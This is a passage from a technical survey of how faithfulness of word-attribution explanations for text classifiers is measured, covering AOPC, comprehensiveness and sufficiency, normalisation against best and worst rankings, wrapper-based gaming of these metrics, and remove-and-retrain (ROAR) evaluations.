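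More likely, DAttn predicts the majority class for nearly every pair. In the MRPC test set, 1,147 of the 1,725 pairs are paraphrases, according to the Association for Computational Linguistics' results page *Paraphrase Identification (State of the art)*. A classifier that always answered "paraphrase" would be 66.5% accurate. DAttn was 68.3% accurate, which amounts to about 31 more correct pairs on the full test set.

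If DAttn predicts "paraphrase" by default when it has little evidence, any few words will reproduce most of its predictions. This default would also explain the degradation scores, because a classifier biased towards one answer regardless of the text will be nearly as confident about an empty pair as about a whole one, which makes the score's denominator small.

This is still an inference, and one figure counts against the strongest version of it. DAttn's accuracy was 73.77% on the validation set, the examples used for tuning. *GLUE* (2018), a benchmark that includes MRPC, gives the share of paraphrases as 68%. If the validation set has about the same share, DAttn did roughly six percentage points better than it would have by always answering "paraphrase". To do that, it must have answered "not a paraphrase" on at least 6% of the pairs, and probably on more, because some of those answers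 will have been wrong.

Accuracy alone doesn't show how often DAttn gives each label. A classifier could answer "not a paraphrase" on a third of the test pairs and still score 68.3% if about half of those answers were wrong. Evaluators can check by counting the predicted labels, running the classifier on an empty pair, and measuring the post-hoc accuracy of random words separately for each label.

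The F1 score for paraphrases would not have revealed the problem. *GLUE* recommends reporting it alongside accuracy because the classes are unbalanced, but always answering "paraphrase" gives an F1 of 79.9%, which is higher than the scores of several real systems on ACL's page.

The task can be learned, since ACL lists a system from 2013 with an accuracy of 80.4%. But DAttn had learned little from MRPC's roughly 4,000 training pairs, so there was little for an attribution to explain. We can therefore learn almost nothing about the five methods from the post-hoc accuracy on this data set.

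On the other data sets, post-hoc accuracy favours GMASK, which is trained to maximise almost the same quantity. IMASK has the same objective, so comparing GMASK with IMASK is fairer than comparing it with LIME. AOPC and the degradation score are further from that objective and give better evidence of GMASK's quality, provided that the classifier uses the text.

### Three architectures and one masking test

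In *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) compared explanations across BERT, a convolutional network and an LSTM. They trained five copies of each from different random seeds on e-SNLI, on film reviews and on tweets labelled by sentiment. They then masked from 0% to 100% of the tokens in steps of 10%, most important first, and measured the classifier's F1 averaged over the classes, which depends on the correct labels rather than on the probability of the predicted class.

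They summarised each curve as an area, where a lower value is better. Their formula gives the area under the drop in performance, for which a higher value would be better, but the published numbers fit the area under the performance curve itself. The table shows some of their results for BERT.

| Method | e-SNLI | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 56.05 | 49.26 | 56.45 |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 38.01 | 49.05 | 39.29 |
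| Gradient × input, L2 norm | 37.05 | 50.22 | 37.04 |
| Gradient × input, mean | 56.98 | 64.47 | 55.52 |
| LIME | 48.14 | 59.04 | 42.17 |
| Shapley value sampling | 56.05 | 65.84 | 52.99 |
| Occlusion | 55.24 | 69.00 | 52.23 |

Gradient × input appears twice because it produces a number for every dimension of a token's embedding, and these can be combined into one score using either the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of their squares) or the mean. On e-SNLI, the L2 norm gives the best result in the table, while the mean does slightly worse than random. Atanasova and colleagues suspect that averaging so many values smooths out the differences between tokens. The choice between the L2 norm and the mean matters more here than the choice between gradients and LIME, and a paper that reported only "gradient × input" would leave it out.

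On film reviews, the best method beats random by 0.21, and its results vary between the five copies with a standard deviation of 9.16. Occlusion is almost 20 points worse than random. The test set has 199 reviews, averaging 835 tokens, so the small lead over random should not be taken as evidence that the best method is better.

LIME's results also conflict with those of ERASER, where it had by far the highest comprehensiveness on e-SNLI. One possible reason is that DeYoung and colleagues tracked the predicted class, while Atanasova and colleagues tracked correct answers. If a classifier wrongly labels a review negative because of the word *waste*, masking *waste* may correct the mistake. Performance then goes up, which makes the attribution's score worse even though it identified the right word. But BERT made few mistakes on e-SNLI, so this probably explains only a small part of the conflict.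 The two studies also used different models, cuts and versions of LIME.

### Does a simpler network get more faithful explanations?

Atanasova and colleagues conclude that the convolutional network had the best faithfulness scores for seven of nine explanation methods, and suggest that this is because of its simple design. In their table, it has the lowest area for six of the nine methods on e-SNLI and four on tweets. On film reviews, the LSTM has the lowest area for all nine.

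The LSTM was also by far the worst classifier of film reviews, with an F1 of 0.567 compared with BERT's 0.856. Its curve starts lower, so the area under it will tend to be smaller even if the ranking is no better. A rough correction is to divide each model's lowest area by the area there would be under its curve if its F1 never fell.

| Data set | Model | F1 on whole texts | Lowest area | Corrected area |
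|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | BERT | 0.892 | 37.05 | 0.42 |
| e-SNLI | Convolutional | 0.768 | 31.55 | 0.41 |
| e-SNLI | LSTM | 0.793 | 37.95 | 0.48 |
| Film reviews | BERT | 0.856 | 49.05 | 0.57 |
| Film reviews | Convolutional | 0.773 | 49.04 | 0.63 |
| Film reviews | LSTM | 0.567 | 35.87 | 0.63 |
| Tweets | BERT | 0.781 | 37.04 | 0.47 |
| Tweets | Convolutional | 0.730 | 35.60 | 0.49 |
| Tweets | LSTM | 0.727 | 36.75 | 0.51 |

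With the correction, the convolutional network's lead over BERT on e-SNLI nearly disappears, and on film reviews the LSTM goes from first place to a tie for last. The correction ignores where the curves end, so it is too crude to show that BERT's explanations are more faithful. But the original areas don't support a claim about architecture either.

### Averaging hides the conflict

Besides faithfulness, Atanasova and colleagues measured qualities such as agreement with the words that people had marked as important, and what they call confidence indication, which is how well someone could predict the classifier's confidence from the attribution scores. The methods that did best on these measures did not always do best on masking. On e-SNLI with BERT, Shapley value sampling tied with random scores on the masking test, but its scores predicted the model's confidence with an average error of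 0.158 when every level of confidence was given equal weight. The error was 0.269 for plain gradients averaged over the embedding and 0.276 for random scores.

They then rescaled all these measures and averaged them. On e-SNLI with BERT, LIME had the highest average at 0.809, just ahead of gradient × input with the L2 norm at 0.796, although LIME's area on the masking test was 11 points worse. The average doesn't measure any single quality, because it combines faithfulness, plausibility and several kinds of consistency.

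Wu and Ong (2021), in *On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT*, found a sharper conflict on four sentiment data sets. One of their methods traces attention weights back through BERT's layers. Deleting words in the order it gave lowered accuracy about as slowly as deleting them at random. Yet the method's scores were stable when they retrained BERT from a different random start. The old and new scores correlated at between 0.73 and 0.85, depending on the data set. A study that reported only stability would therefore have made this method look reliable.

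### What to report when measures conflict

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for anyone who publishes attributions for images, tabular data or text. They do not present it as an agreed standard. The table applies each item to a study of word-level explanations.

| Item | What the study should state |
|---|---|
| R1. Model and output | The classifier, its training data, and whether the scores explain a probability, a raw score or the loss |
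| R2. Features and display | Whether the features are words or word pieces, how piece scores were combined, and whether signs were kept |
| R3. Baseline | The reference input, such as a zero embedding for integrated gradients |
| R4. Meaning of absence | What the method does to a word to make it count as missing |
| R5. Path or sampling | For example, how LIME draws its altered texts |
| R6. Axioms | Which general properties the method satisfies and which it doesn't |
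| R7. Approximation | The number of samples or steps, the random seeds and the uncertainty |
| R8. Sanity checks | Whether the attribution changes when the model's weights or the training labels are randomised |
| R9. Evaluation | At least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability |
| R10. Known failures | Which known problems probably affect this setting |

Following R2 would have revealed the choice between the L2 norm and the mean, and following R7 would show how much of LIME's variation comes from its random sampling. But a study could satisfy R9 with one stability measure and AOPC as its only faithfulness measure, and its readers would not learn that the degradation score gave a different order. Elsewhere in the survey, Sarpong and Commey do recommend using several different measures and reporting where they disagree. They cite Tomsett and colleagues, who found that popular faithfulness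 measures correlate only weakly and that the best method on one measure is often the worst on another.

The survey also gives a procedure for cases where two methods explain the same prediction differently. The researcher first checks that both methods explain the same output in terms of the same features, then compares what each counts as a missing feature, and then compares their approximation errors. The researcher should report a real disagreement only if all of these match. LIME and IBA fail the second check because LIME removes words from the text while IBA adds noise inside the network, so it isn't surprising that they rank words differently.

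That doesn't settle which measure to trust when AOPC ranks one method higher and the degradation score ranks the other higher. To decide, the evaluator needs information that isn't on the checklist. The most useful additions are separate MoRF and LeRF curves, the same curves for random rankings, and the probabilities for whole and empty texts. A count of predicted labels would reveal a case like DAttn on MRPC. The evaluator should also resample the test texts many times and recompute how each measure ranks the methods, because a difference between the two orders may be due to chance.

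Publishing the word rankings takes little effort and lets other people try different measures. The code by Chen and colleagues saves the words of each test example in order of importance. All three of their measures depend only on that order, so anyone with the saved rankings and the trained classifier could recompute AOPC with a different number of removals without rerunning the explanation methods.

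If LIME and IBA still swap ranks after these checks, the study should report both results without naming an overall winner. The choice then depends on what the explanation is for. An email program that highlights three words to show why it flagged a message needs to get those three right, but the user never sees how the rest are ranked, so AOPC with a small number of removals is the better guide. An auditor who wants to show that a customer's name had no effect on a decision needs a method that ranks unimportant words last, and should look at the LeRF curve, then remove the name and rerun the classifier.

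## Comparing scores between models

A higher AOPC or comprehensiveness score doesn't establish that one classifier's explanations are more faithful than another's, because the score also depends on how many words a model relies on and how it combines them. Researchers still draw this conclusion after applying one explanation method to two models and comparing their scores.

### Perfect explanations with unequal scores

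Edin and colleagues demonstrate this with models simple enough to solve by hand. Two of them are linear, with four inputs that are 1 if a word is present and 0 if it is missing:

$$f_1(x) = 0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4$$

$$f_2(x) = 0.0x_1 + 0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4$$

Both models output 1 when all four words are present, and each word's contribution is its coefficient. Removing the words of $f_1$ from most to least important lowers the output by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and then 1.0, so comprehensiveness, averaged here over every removal, is 0.75. For $f_2$ the drops are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, and the average is 0.90. Both attributions are exactly right, but $f_2$ scores higher because it puts most of its weight on one word. It also does better on sufficiency, where lower is better, with 0.35 against 0.50. Edin and colleagues accept that relying on few words may be a good property in a model,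 but they think evaluators should measure it separately.

The other two models combine words in pairs. One needs only one word from each pair (OR), and the other needs both (AND):

$$f_3(x) = 0.7(x_1 \lor x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \lor x_4)$$

$$f_4(x) = 0.7(x_1 \land x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \land x_4)$$

Edin and colleagues tried every possible order of removal to find the highest and lowest AOPC for each model.

| Model | Lowest possible AOPC | Highest possible AOPC |
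|---|---|---|
| $f_1$, linear, weight spread out | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| $f_2$, linear, weight concentrated | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| $f_3$, OR | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| $f_4$, AND | 0.65 | 0.925 |

The worst ranking for the AND model scores higher than the best ranking for the OR model. Removing one word of a pair disables the pair in the AND model, whereas the OR model's output stays the same until both words are removed. The invented classifier for "a moving superb film" resembles the OR model, and even a perfect explanation of it scored only 0.3125.

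### Measuring against the best and worst rankings

Normalized AOPC places a ranking's score between these two limits:

$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{lowest}}{\text{highest} - \text{lowest}}$$

For comprehensiveness, 1 means that no order of removal would score higher on this text and 0 means that none would score lower. The true attributions for $f_1$ and $f_2$ now both score 1. (The paper's displayed formula has the highest score in the numerator where the lowest should be, but its algorithm subtracts the lowest.)

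For short texts, an evaluator can find the limits by exhaustive search. Edin and colleagues say this takes $N!$ runs of the classifier for $N$ words, which is 479 million for 12 words. But the classifier's output depends on which words are missing, not the order of removal, so it has to run only once for each of the $2^N$ subsets, or 4,096 times for 12 words. Even so, a 30-word text would need about a billion runs.

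Edin and colleagues use beam search for longer texts. To find the upper limit, the search extends each ordering it has kept by each remaining word in turn, masks that word as well, and adds the new drop in output to a running total. It keeps the $B$ orderings with the highest totals and repeats this until every word has a place. A second search keeps the lowest totals to find the lower limit. The two searches together take about $BN^2$ runs, compared with $N$ for ordinary AOPC.

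A narrow beam can miss the limit. In the OR model, no single removal changes the output, so a search that keeps only one ordering must break a tie at the first step. If it removes $x_3$ first, it removes $x_4$ next for a drop of 0.3 and ends with an AOPC of 0.40 instead of 0.60. A perfect ranking would then get a normalised score of 3.67. A score above 1 therefore means that the beam was too narrow. Edin and colleagues recommend starting with a beam of one and doubling it until the limits stay the same twice in a row.

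With a beam of five, the search took about a minute for BERT on a 100-token text and about ten minutes on a 512-token text, running on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. At that rate, a thousand 100-token texts would take nearly 17 hours. The evaluator can reuse the limits for every explanation method tested on the same model and texts.

### What changed after normalisation

Edin and colleagues tested eight explanation methods on twelve publicly available classifiers. On Yelp reviews of at most 12 words, the upper limit of AOPC was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on IMDB and around 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. An AOPC of 0.25 would therefore be close to the maximum for the first model but poor for the second.

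They then used Kendall's tau to compare rankings before and after normalisation on longer texts.

| Data set | Models, comprehensiveness | Models, sufficiency | Methods, comprehensiveness | Methods, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.0 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

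Normalisation generally changed the order of the models much more than the order of the methods within a model. Sufficiency on SNLI was an exception, since the order of the models didn't change. Edin and colleagues used only three models each for SNLI and AG News, so the coefficients for those datasets are based on very few comparisons.

Normalising can't reorder methods on a single text, because every method has the same two limits there. The order must have changed because of averaging, since dividing by the range gives more weight to texts where the highest and lowest scores are close together. If the limits on a text are 0.01 and 0.02, a difference of 0.005 between two methods becomes 0.5. The degradation score has a similar weakness when its denominator is small.

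The models trained on AG News needed a beam size of 1,000 for their limits to settle, although the articles had a median of 37 words. A search that wide runs the classifier about 1.4 million times for one article, roughly as many as for a 512-token text with a beam size of five. Edin and colleagues suspect that these models, like the OR model, change their output only when several words are removed together, but they haven't confirmed it.

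Scores still differed between models after normalisation. DecompX, a method that traces each token's contribution through all the layers of a transformer, had the best results on longer Yelp reviews. Its normalised comprehensiveness was 0.75 for a BERT model trained on IMDB and 0.44 for a RoBERTa model trained on the same data. The other methods also did much worse on RoBERTa. Edin and colleagues suggest that the assumptions behind current methods, such as that words contribute independently, may fit RoBERTa less well.

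The toy models suggest another possible reason. The Shapley–Shubik method gives the same attributions for the OR model and the AND model: 0.35 each for $x_1$ and $x_2$, and 0.15 each for $x_3$ and $x_4$. Its normalised comprehensiveness is 1 for the OR model but only 0.73 for the AND model. To reach 1 on the AND model, a ranking has to break both pairs in its first two removals, which means ranking a word with an attribution of 0.15 above one with 0.35. Few people would call that ranking more faithful. So a gap like the one between BERT and RoBERTa could reflect how the models combine words, even after normalisation.

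### Normalising by the empty text

A cheaper correction is several years older. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, tested words and passages that people had marked as evidence, and divided each score by what they call the null difference:

$$\Delta = \max(0,\; p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid \varnothing))$$

Here $\varnothing$ is the empty text. Normalised comprehensiveness is the drop from removing the rationale $r$, divided by $\Delta$. Normalised sufficiency works out as

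$$1 - \frac{\max(0,\; p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid r))}{\Delta}$$

so a higher value is better, unlike in ERASER. Carton and colleagues limit both measures to the range from 0 to 1. This needs only one extra run of the classifier per text.

The correction deals with classifiers that favour one label by default. Suppose a moderation model gives a harmless comment a 0.95 probability of being harmless and an empty comment 0.90. If two irrelevant words from the comment get 0.92 on their own, the raw drop is only 0.03, so the words look almost sufficient. The normalised score is $1 - 0.03/0.05 = 0.40$, because the full comment raises the probability by only 0.05 over the empty one.

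Carton and colleagues found this pattern with RoBERTa on Wikipedia comments labelled for personal attacks. People had marked almost nothing in the harmless comments, but these nearly empty rationales had high sufficiency. Normalisation sharply reduced that sufficiency. On FEVER, removing the evidence had affected predictions more for refuted claims than for supported ones, and normalisation eliminated most of that difference. The difference between classes remained on film reviews and MultiRC, so a default label can't explain it there.

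Dividing by the null difference does not solve the problem that Edin and colleagues describe. All four toy models output 1 with every word present and 0 with none, so $\Delta$ is 1 and their scores do not change. The rescaling in the degradation score has the same limitation, because it divides by the average of a similar difference. The correction also fails if the classifier is at least as confident about the empty text as about the full one, because $\Delta$ is then zero and the scores are undefined.

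Researchers still use corrections of this kind. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) adopts the measures of Carton and colleagues and describes them as fairer across models and tasks, which is true to the extent that they correct for default labels. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) divides comprehensiveness by the model's probability on the full text. This adjusts for the model's initial confidence but would also leave the toy models' scores unchanged.

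Carton and colleagues warn against careless comparisons between models. The human rationales had lower sufficiency for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or a random forest on five of six data sets, although RoBERTa was the most accurate model. RoBERTa's accuracy settled after one pass through the training data, but normalised sufficiency and comprehensiveness continued to fluctuate. Two versions of the same network saved at different points in training could therefore be equally accurate but score differently.

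### Raising a score without changing the explanation

Two models can give the same predictions and explanations on ordinary texts and still get very different scores. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues built such pairs by putting a wrapper around an existing classifier. The wrapper contains a second BERT model trained to recognise whether a text is whole, consists only of an explanation, or has had its explanation removed.

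The original classifier still handles whole texts. The wrapper gives a label a probability of 1 if it detects an explanation for that label, and 0 if it detects a text without its explanation. Hsia and colleagues used the top 10% of tokens as the explanation. The table shows comprehensiveness on two of ERASER's data sets.

| Method | Movie Reviews, original | Movie Reviews, with wrapper | BoolQ, original | BoolQ, with wrapper |
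|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.59 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| Random | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.65 |

The classifiers' F1 was the same with and without the wrapper. On film reviews, random words scored 0.65 with the wrapper, well above LIME's 0.38 without it. The random rows are identical for the two data sets, which may be a copying error, but the other rows show the same effect. Sufficiency improved much less on film reviews, by an average of 0.05, because the classifier was already 85.8% confident on average when it received only the top words.

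Normalized AOPC probably wouldn't expose the wrapper, because its limits come from the same altered model and the wrapper makes the given explanation close to the best possible one for that model. The score is correct in a narrow sense, since removing those words does change the wrapped model's answer, but it has nothing to do with how the model labels a whole review.

Nobody is likely to deploy a classifier like this, and Hsia and colleagues don't claim that existing results come from such tricks. They worry about what happens when researchers try to maximise the scores. A training method that rewards high comprehensiveness could unintentionally teach a network to treat incomplete texts differently.

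Something similar has happened with plausibility. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, trained sentiment classifiers to give attributions that match the words people had marked. When they trained on the top layer's attention weights, attention's agreement with the human markings rose from 35.6 to 78.6, on a scale where random scores would get about 50. Agreement changed by at most 5.5 points for the five attribution methods not used in training, and for DecompX, applied to the whole classifier, it went from 58.5 to 58.4. They conclude that training had changed the top layer without making the classifier rely much more on the marked words. Comparisons of a model before and after such training should use an attribution method that the training did not target.

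### Similar accuracy, different responses to masking

Scores can diverge even between models with no wrapper or special training. Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Robust Infidelity*, compared publicly available BERT and RoBERTa classifiers on four data sets. They ranked the tokens with integrated gradients and replaced them one at a time with the unknown-word token, most important first, until the predicted label changed. Their fidelity score is 100 minus the average percentage of tokens replaced, and a text whose label never changes counts as 100% replaced.

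The last column of the table, calculated from the two before it, gives the average share of tokens replaced in texts whose label changed.

| Data set | Model | F1 | Fidelity | Label never changed | Tokens replaced before a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | BERT | 91.0 | 49.1 | 35.0% | 24% |
| SST-2 | RoBERTa | 92.0 | 45.5 | 35.5% | 29% |
| Wikipedia Toxic Comments | BERT | 90.3 | 30.4 | 9.0% | 67% |
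| Wikipedia Toxic Comments | RoBERTa | 90.7 | 11.8 | 86.0% | 16% |
| Civil Comments | BERT | 83.6 | 10.3 | 88.0% | 14% |
| Civil Comments | RoBERTa | 83.0 | 5.0 | 94.0% | 17% |
| Climate tweets | BERT | 65.0 | 67.8 | 5.5% | 28% |
| Climate tweets | RoBERTa | 74.6 | 72.2 | 14.0% | 16% |

On the Wikipedia comments, the two models are almost equally accurate, but BERT's fidelity is more than twice as high. About 91% of these comments are harmless, and removing words from a harmless comment is very unlikely to make it toxic. RoBERTa kept its label on 86% of the texts, which seems sensible. BERT changed its label on 91% of them, so it must have labelled many harmless comments toxic once enough words were missing, and this raised its fidelity score.

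The result reverses when only the texts whose label changed are counted. Changing the label took replacing 16% of the tokens for RoBERTa and 67% for BERT. That isn't a fair comparison either, because the two figures come from different texts. RoBERTa's texts are probably mostly toxic comments, where replacing an insult or two would be enough to change the label.

A film-review example shows how an explanation can identify the right words and still get the lowest fidelity. A classifier gave "The beautiful images and solemn words" a 99.1% probability of being positive. Replacing the three top-ranked words, *beautiful*, *images* and *solemn*, reduced this to 71.7%. Replacing more words raised the probability back to 94.8%, so the label never changed. AOPC would also be lower, because the later replacements reduce the average drop in probability. Edin and colleagues also suspect that measures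 based on a change of label give better scores to models that rely on few words, as AOPC does.

In 2021, Yoo and Qi found lower scores for RoBERTa than for BERT and suggested that RoBERTa might be less interpretable. Crothers and colleagues attribute such differences to the way each model responds to masked text. Edin and colleagues found a gap after normalisation, which suggests that this explanation may be incomplete, but they used different classifiers and a different test.

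Yoo and Qi also reported that adversarial training, in which a model learns from texts altered to fool it, seemed to improve faithfulness. Crothers and colleagues repeated this with four kinds of attack and found no consistent effect. On unaltered Civil Comments texts, BERT's fidelity rose from 10.3 to between 32.1 and 80.5, depending on the attack used in training. On SST-2, it went from 49.1 to between 45.4 and 49.9.

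### Comparisons that hold up

Comparing explanation methods on a single classifier is still sound as long as the texts and the removal operation stay the same. Crothers et al. and Edin et al. both accept such comparisons, for which ordinary AOPC is normally enough. Edin et al. add that they haven't tested enough models and tasks to rule out exceptions. In the 2021 study, a reader can therefore compare GMASK with LIME on BERT, but not GMASK's AOPC on BERT with its AOPC on DAttn.

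A study of several models can still compare how methods rank within each one. If integrated gradients beats LIME on BERT, RoBERTa and DAttn, the result is useful and doesn't require the three models' scores to be on the same scale.

Claims about the models themselves need normalised scores, even if the models differ only in their random seed. This particularly affects studies of training methods, because different methods always produce different networks. Edin and colleagues list Chen and Ji's comparison of word-mask models with ordinary ones among eleven potentially misleading studies. The same problem affects studies of compression such as *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), which uses comprehensiveness and sufficiency to study how removing attention layers from a language model affects the faithfulness of its explanations. If removing layers makes a model rely on fewer words, comprehensiveness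 can rise even though the attributions are no more accurate.

An evaluator who does compare models should run them on the same texts with the same removal operation, train each several times from different seeds, and publish the limits with the normalised scores. The evaluator should also report the share of texts whose label never changes for each predicted label. If one model still scores higher, the evaluator can say that the method's rankings come closer to the best possible ones for that model under that removal operation. To say that the model's explanations are more faithful, the evaluator would need evidence that the model's behaviour on incomplete texts reflects how it handles whole ones.

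## Retraining, and training models to read masked text

A classifier's behaviour on incomplete texts is better evidence about an explanation if the classifier was trained on incomplete texts. Researchers can either remove the top-scored words from the whole training set and train a new classifier on what remains, or train a single classifier on randomly masked texts before testing any explanation.

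### Remove and retrain

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced the first approach for images and called it ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It works as follows:

1. Train a classifier on ordinary data.
2. Run the explanation method on every example in the training and test sets.
3. In each example, replace the top-scored features, say 10% of them, with an uninformative value. For images, this is the average colour.
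4. Train a new classifier from scratch on the altered training set and measure its accuracy on the altered test set.
5. Repeat with larger shares, and with randomly chosen features for comparison.

If the explanation method has found important features, accuracy should fall further than it does when the features are chosen at random.

Retraining makes a large difference on ImageNet. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each picture, the accuracy of a network trained on whole pictures fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. Networks trained on pictures altered in this way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels still held enough information to classify most of the pictures, so most of the original fall occurred because the first network had not been trained on altered pictures.

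Gradients, integrated gradients and a third common method did no better than random choice under ROAR. Averaging the squares of 15 noisy estimates, or taking their variance, did much better. Averaging the 15 estimates without squaring them did worse than using a single estimate.

### What accuracy after retraining measures

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that ROAR measures the accuracy of a different network from the one that produced the explanations. *GANMEX* (2020) describes the result as more of an indicator of how well an explanation method identifies the data set's key features. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) similarly relates accuracy after retraining to how much class information remains in the altered data.

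An artificial example from the ROAR paper shows why this matters. Each data point has 16 features. All contain a shared noise term, but only four also contain information about the label. Hooker and colleagues deliberately ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the 12 uninformative ones first. As they removed those 12, accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it didn't fall until all of them were gone. They conclude that ROAR correctly exposed a bad ranking.

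But the uninformative features improve the predictions of a linear model fitted to all 16, because the model can use them to estimate the shared noise and subtract it. If we remove them without retraining, the noise stays in the prediction. The rapid fall therefore reflects what the original model did, whereas ROAR's flat curve shows where the data contain information about the label.

Redundant words cause the opposite error. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, give the example "The movie is great. I really liked it." Suppose a classifier relies on *great* and an attribution ranks that word first. ROAR masks *great* and retrains, the new classifier learns to use *liked*, and accuracy stays high. The attribution looks no better than chance, even though it was right about the original classifier.

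A ROAR curve below the curve for random removal is evidence that the method found features that matter, but a curve at the same level as random removal could mean either a bad attribution or redundant data. Hooker and colleagues test several levels of removal, hoping that accuracy will drop sharply once they have removed the last redundant feature.

### Recomputing importance after each round

Madsen and colleagues address redundancy with Recursive ROAR. They mask the top 10% of tokens in every text and retrain, as in ordinary ROAR. They then run the explanation method again on the new classifier and the masked texts, and mask another 10%. They repeat this until no words remain. In the example, the second classifier relies on *liked*, so a faithful attribution now ranks *liked* first and the next round masks it.

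To summarise the curves, they use the relative area between curves (RACU):

$$\text{RACU} = \frac{\int_0^1 \left( b(r) - p(r) \right) dr}{\int_0^1 \left( b(r) - b(1) \right) dr}$$

Here $p(r)$ is the performance after masking a share $r$ of the tokens in the order set by the attribution, and $b(r)$ is the performance after masking the same share at random. The denominator is based on the assumption that an ideal attribution would bring performance down to its fully masked level at once. If performance averages 0.80 under random masking and 0.65 under the attribution, and is 0.50 with everything masked, then RACU is $0.15 / 0.30$, or 50%. A RACU of zero means that the attribution is no better than random masking.

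The study covers eight data sets and two models, RoBERTa and an LSTM with an attention layer, with five random seeds each. Besides SST, IMDB and SNLI, it uses two sets of hospital records, Anemia and Diabetes, and the three bAbI sets, which are artificial stories with questions that need one, two or three sentences to answer. The table shows RACU in per cent and omits gradient × input, which the study also tested.

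| Data set | LSTM, attention | LSTM, gradient | LSTM, integrated gradients | RoBERTa, gradient | RoBERTa, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 15.7 | 7.6 | 37.8 | 26.1 | 32.9 |
| IMDB | 29.8 | 3.1 | 32.5 | 25.4 | 35.1 |
| SNLI | 36.5 | 18.7 | −13.9 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| Anemia | 7.6 | 1.0 | 4.9 | 18.2 | 12.5 |
| Diabetes | 66.5 | 57.4 | 11.4 | 57.9 | 26.1 |
| bAbI-1 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 59.1 | 64.2 | 48.2 |
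| bAbI-2 | 75.4 | 66.3 | 34.6 | 57.8 | 42.0 |
| bAbI-3 | 77.7 | 73.0 | 25.9 | 34.0 | −27.9 |

No method was best across all models and data sets. On RoBERTa, integrated gradients beat plain gradients on film reviews and sentence pairs but did worse on all three bAbI sets. Results also depended on the model. On SNLI, integrated gradients did worse than random masking for the LSTM but had the highest score of any method for RoBERTa. Attention did well on most data sets, which contradicts much of the earlier work on whether attention weights can serve as explanations. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) used a different test, with artificial clues planted in the data. Madsen and colleagues cite it as also finding that faithfulness depends on the model and the task.

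Some of these figures are very uncertain. The three RoBERTa scores on Anemia have wide, overlapping confidence intervals, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The interval for integrated gradients on bAbI-3 runs from about −77 to −10. The SNLI scores cover only the first of the two input sentences, because the researchers didn't mask the second. With the first sentence fully masked, RoBERTa still scored 71%, compared with 34% for always guessing the most common label, because the second sentence reveals so much about the label.

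On the Diabetes records, gradients beat random masking only under the recursive version. Masking 10% at a time is still a compromise, because smaller steps remove redundant words more efficiently but each step requires another round of training. When Madsen and colleagues masked single tokens in the order given by integrated gradients, retraining after each one, RoBERTa's performance on Diabetes fell to 55% after ten tokens. Masking about 51 tokens in one step had left it at 65%.

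### When the masks give away the label

A classifier retrained on masked text can learn from the pattern of masking, which a fixed classifier can't do. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, a 2019 paper on explaining image classifiers, points out that the retrained model gains extra cues, such as the positions of the missing pixels. Masked words can provide similar cues. Madsen and colleagues compute each attribution for the correct label, so *bad* may rank highly in negative reviews but not in positive ones. Masking then removes *bad* from the negative reviews only. A classifier trained on the result can learn that *bad* means the review is positive, and its accuracy may rise even though the texts contain fewer words. The selectors that Jethani and colleagues studied also revealed the label through their choice of features.

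Madsen and colleagues argue that this leakage can make an attribution look less faithful than it is, but never more. The leakage appeared most clearly on bAbI-3 with RoBERTa, where performance rose slightly at 60% masking. It may therefore partly explain the score of −27.9 there.

### The cost of retraining

Hooker and colleagues tested 18 methods on three data sets at five levels of removal, training five networks for each combination, or 1,350 in total. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) tested eight methods at five levels with three repetitions, which required 120 networks. That was still too many to train on ImageNet, so the paper used the much smaller CIFAR-10.

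Text classifiers often take less computation to retrain because they only need fine-tuning. Even so, ten rounds with five seeds require about 50 fine-tuning runs for one explanation method on one data set. The evaluator also has to recompute explanations for the whole training set in every round, which rules out slow methods. Integrated gradients, which needed 50 gradients per text in this study, accounted for about two-thirds of the total computing time.

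Recursive ROAR gives a result about an architecture trained on a certain task. Madsen and colleagues say it can't evaluate a specific trained model. Recursive ROAR can help a researcher choose an explanation method for future RoBERTa classifiers, but an auditor checking a spam filter already in use needs a different method.

Jethani and colleagues' EVAL-X, which *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) treats as a variation on ROAR, can reduce the amount of retraining. It trains one network on inputs with parts removed at random and uses it to evaluate every explanation method, though this network is still not the classifier under study.

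### Fine-tuning once on random masks

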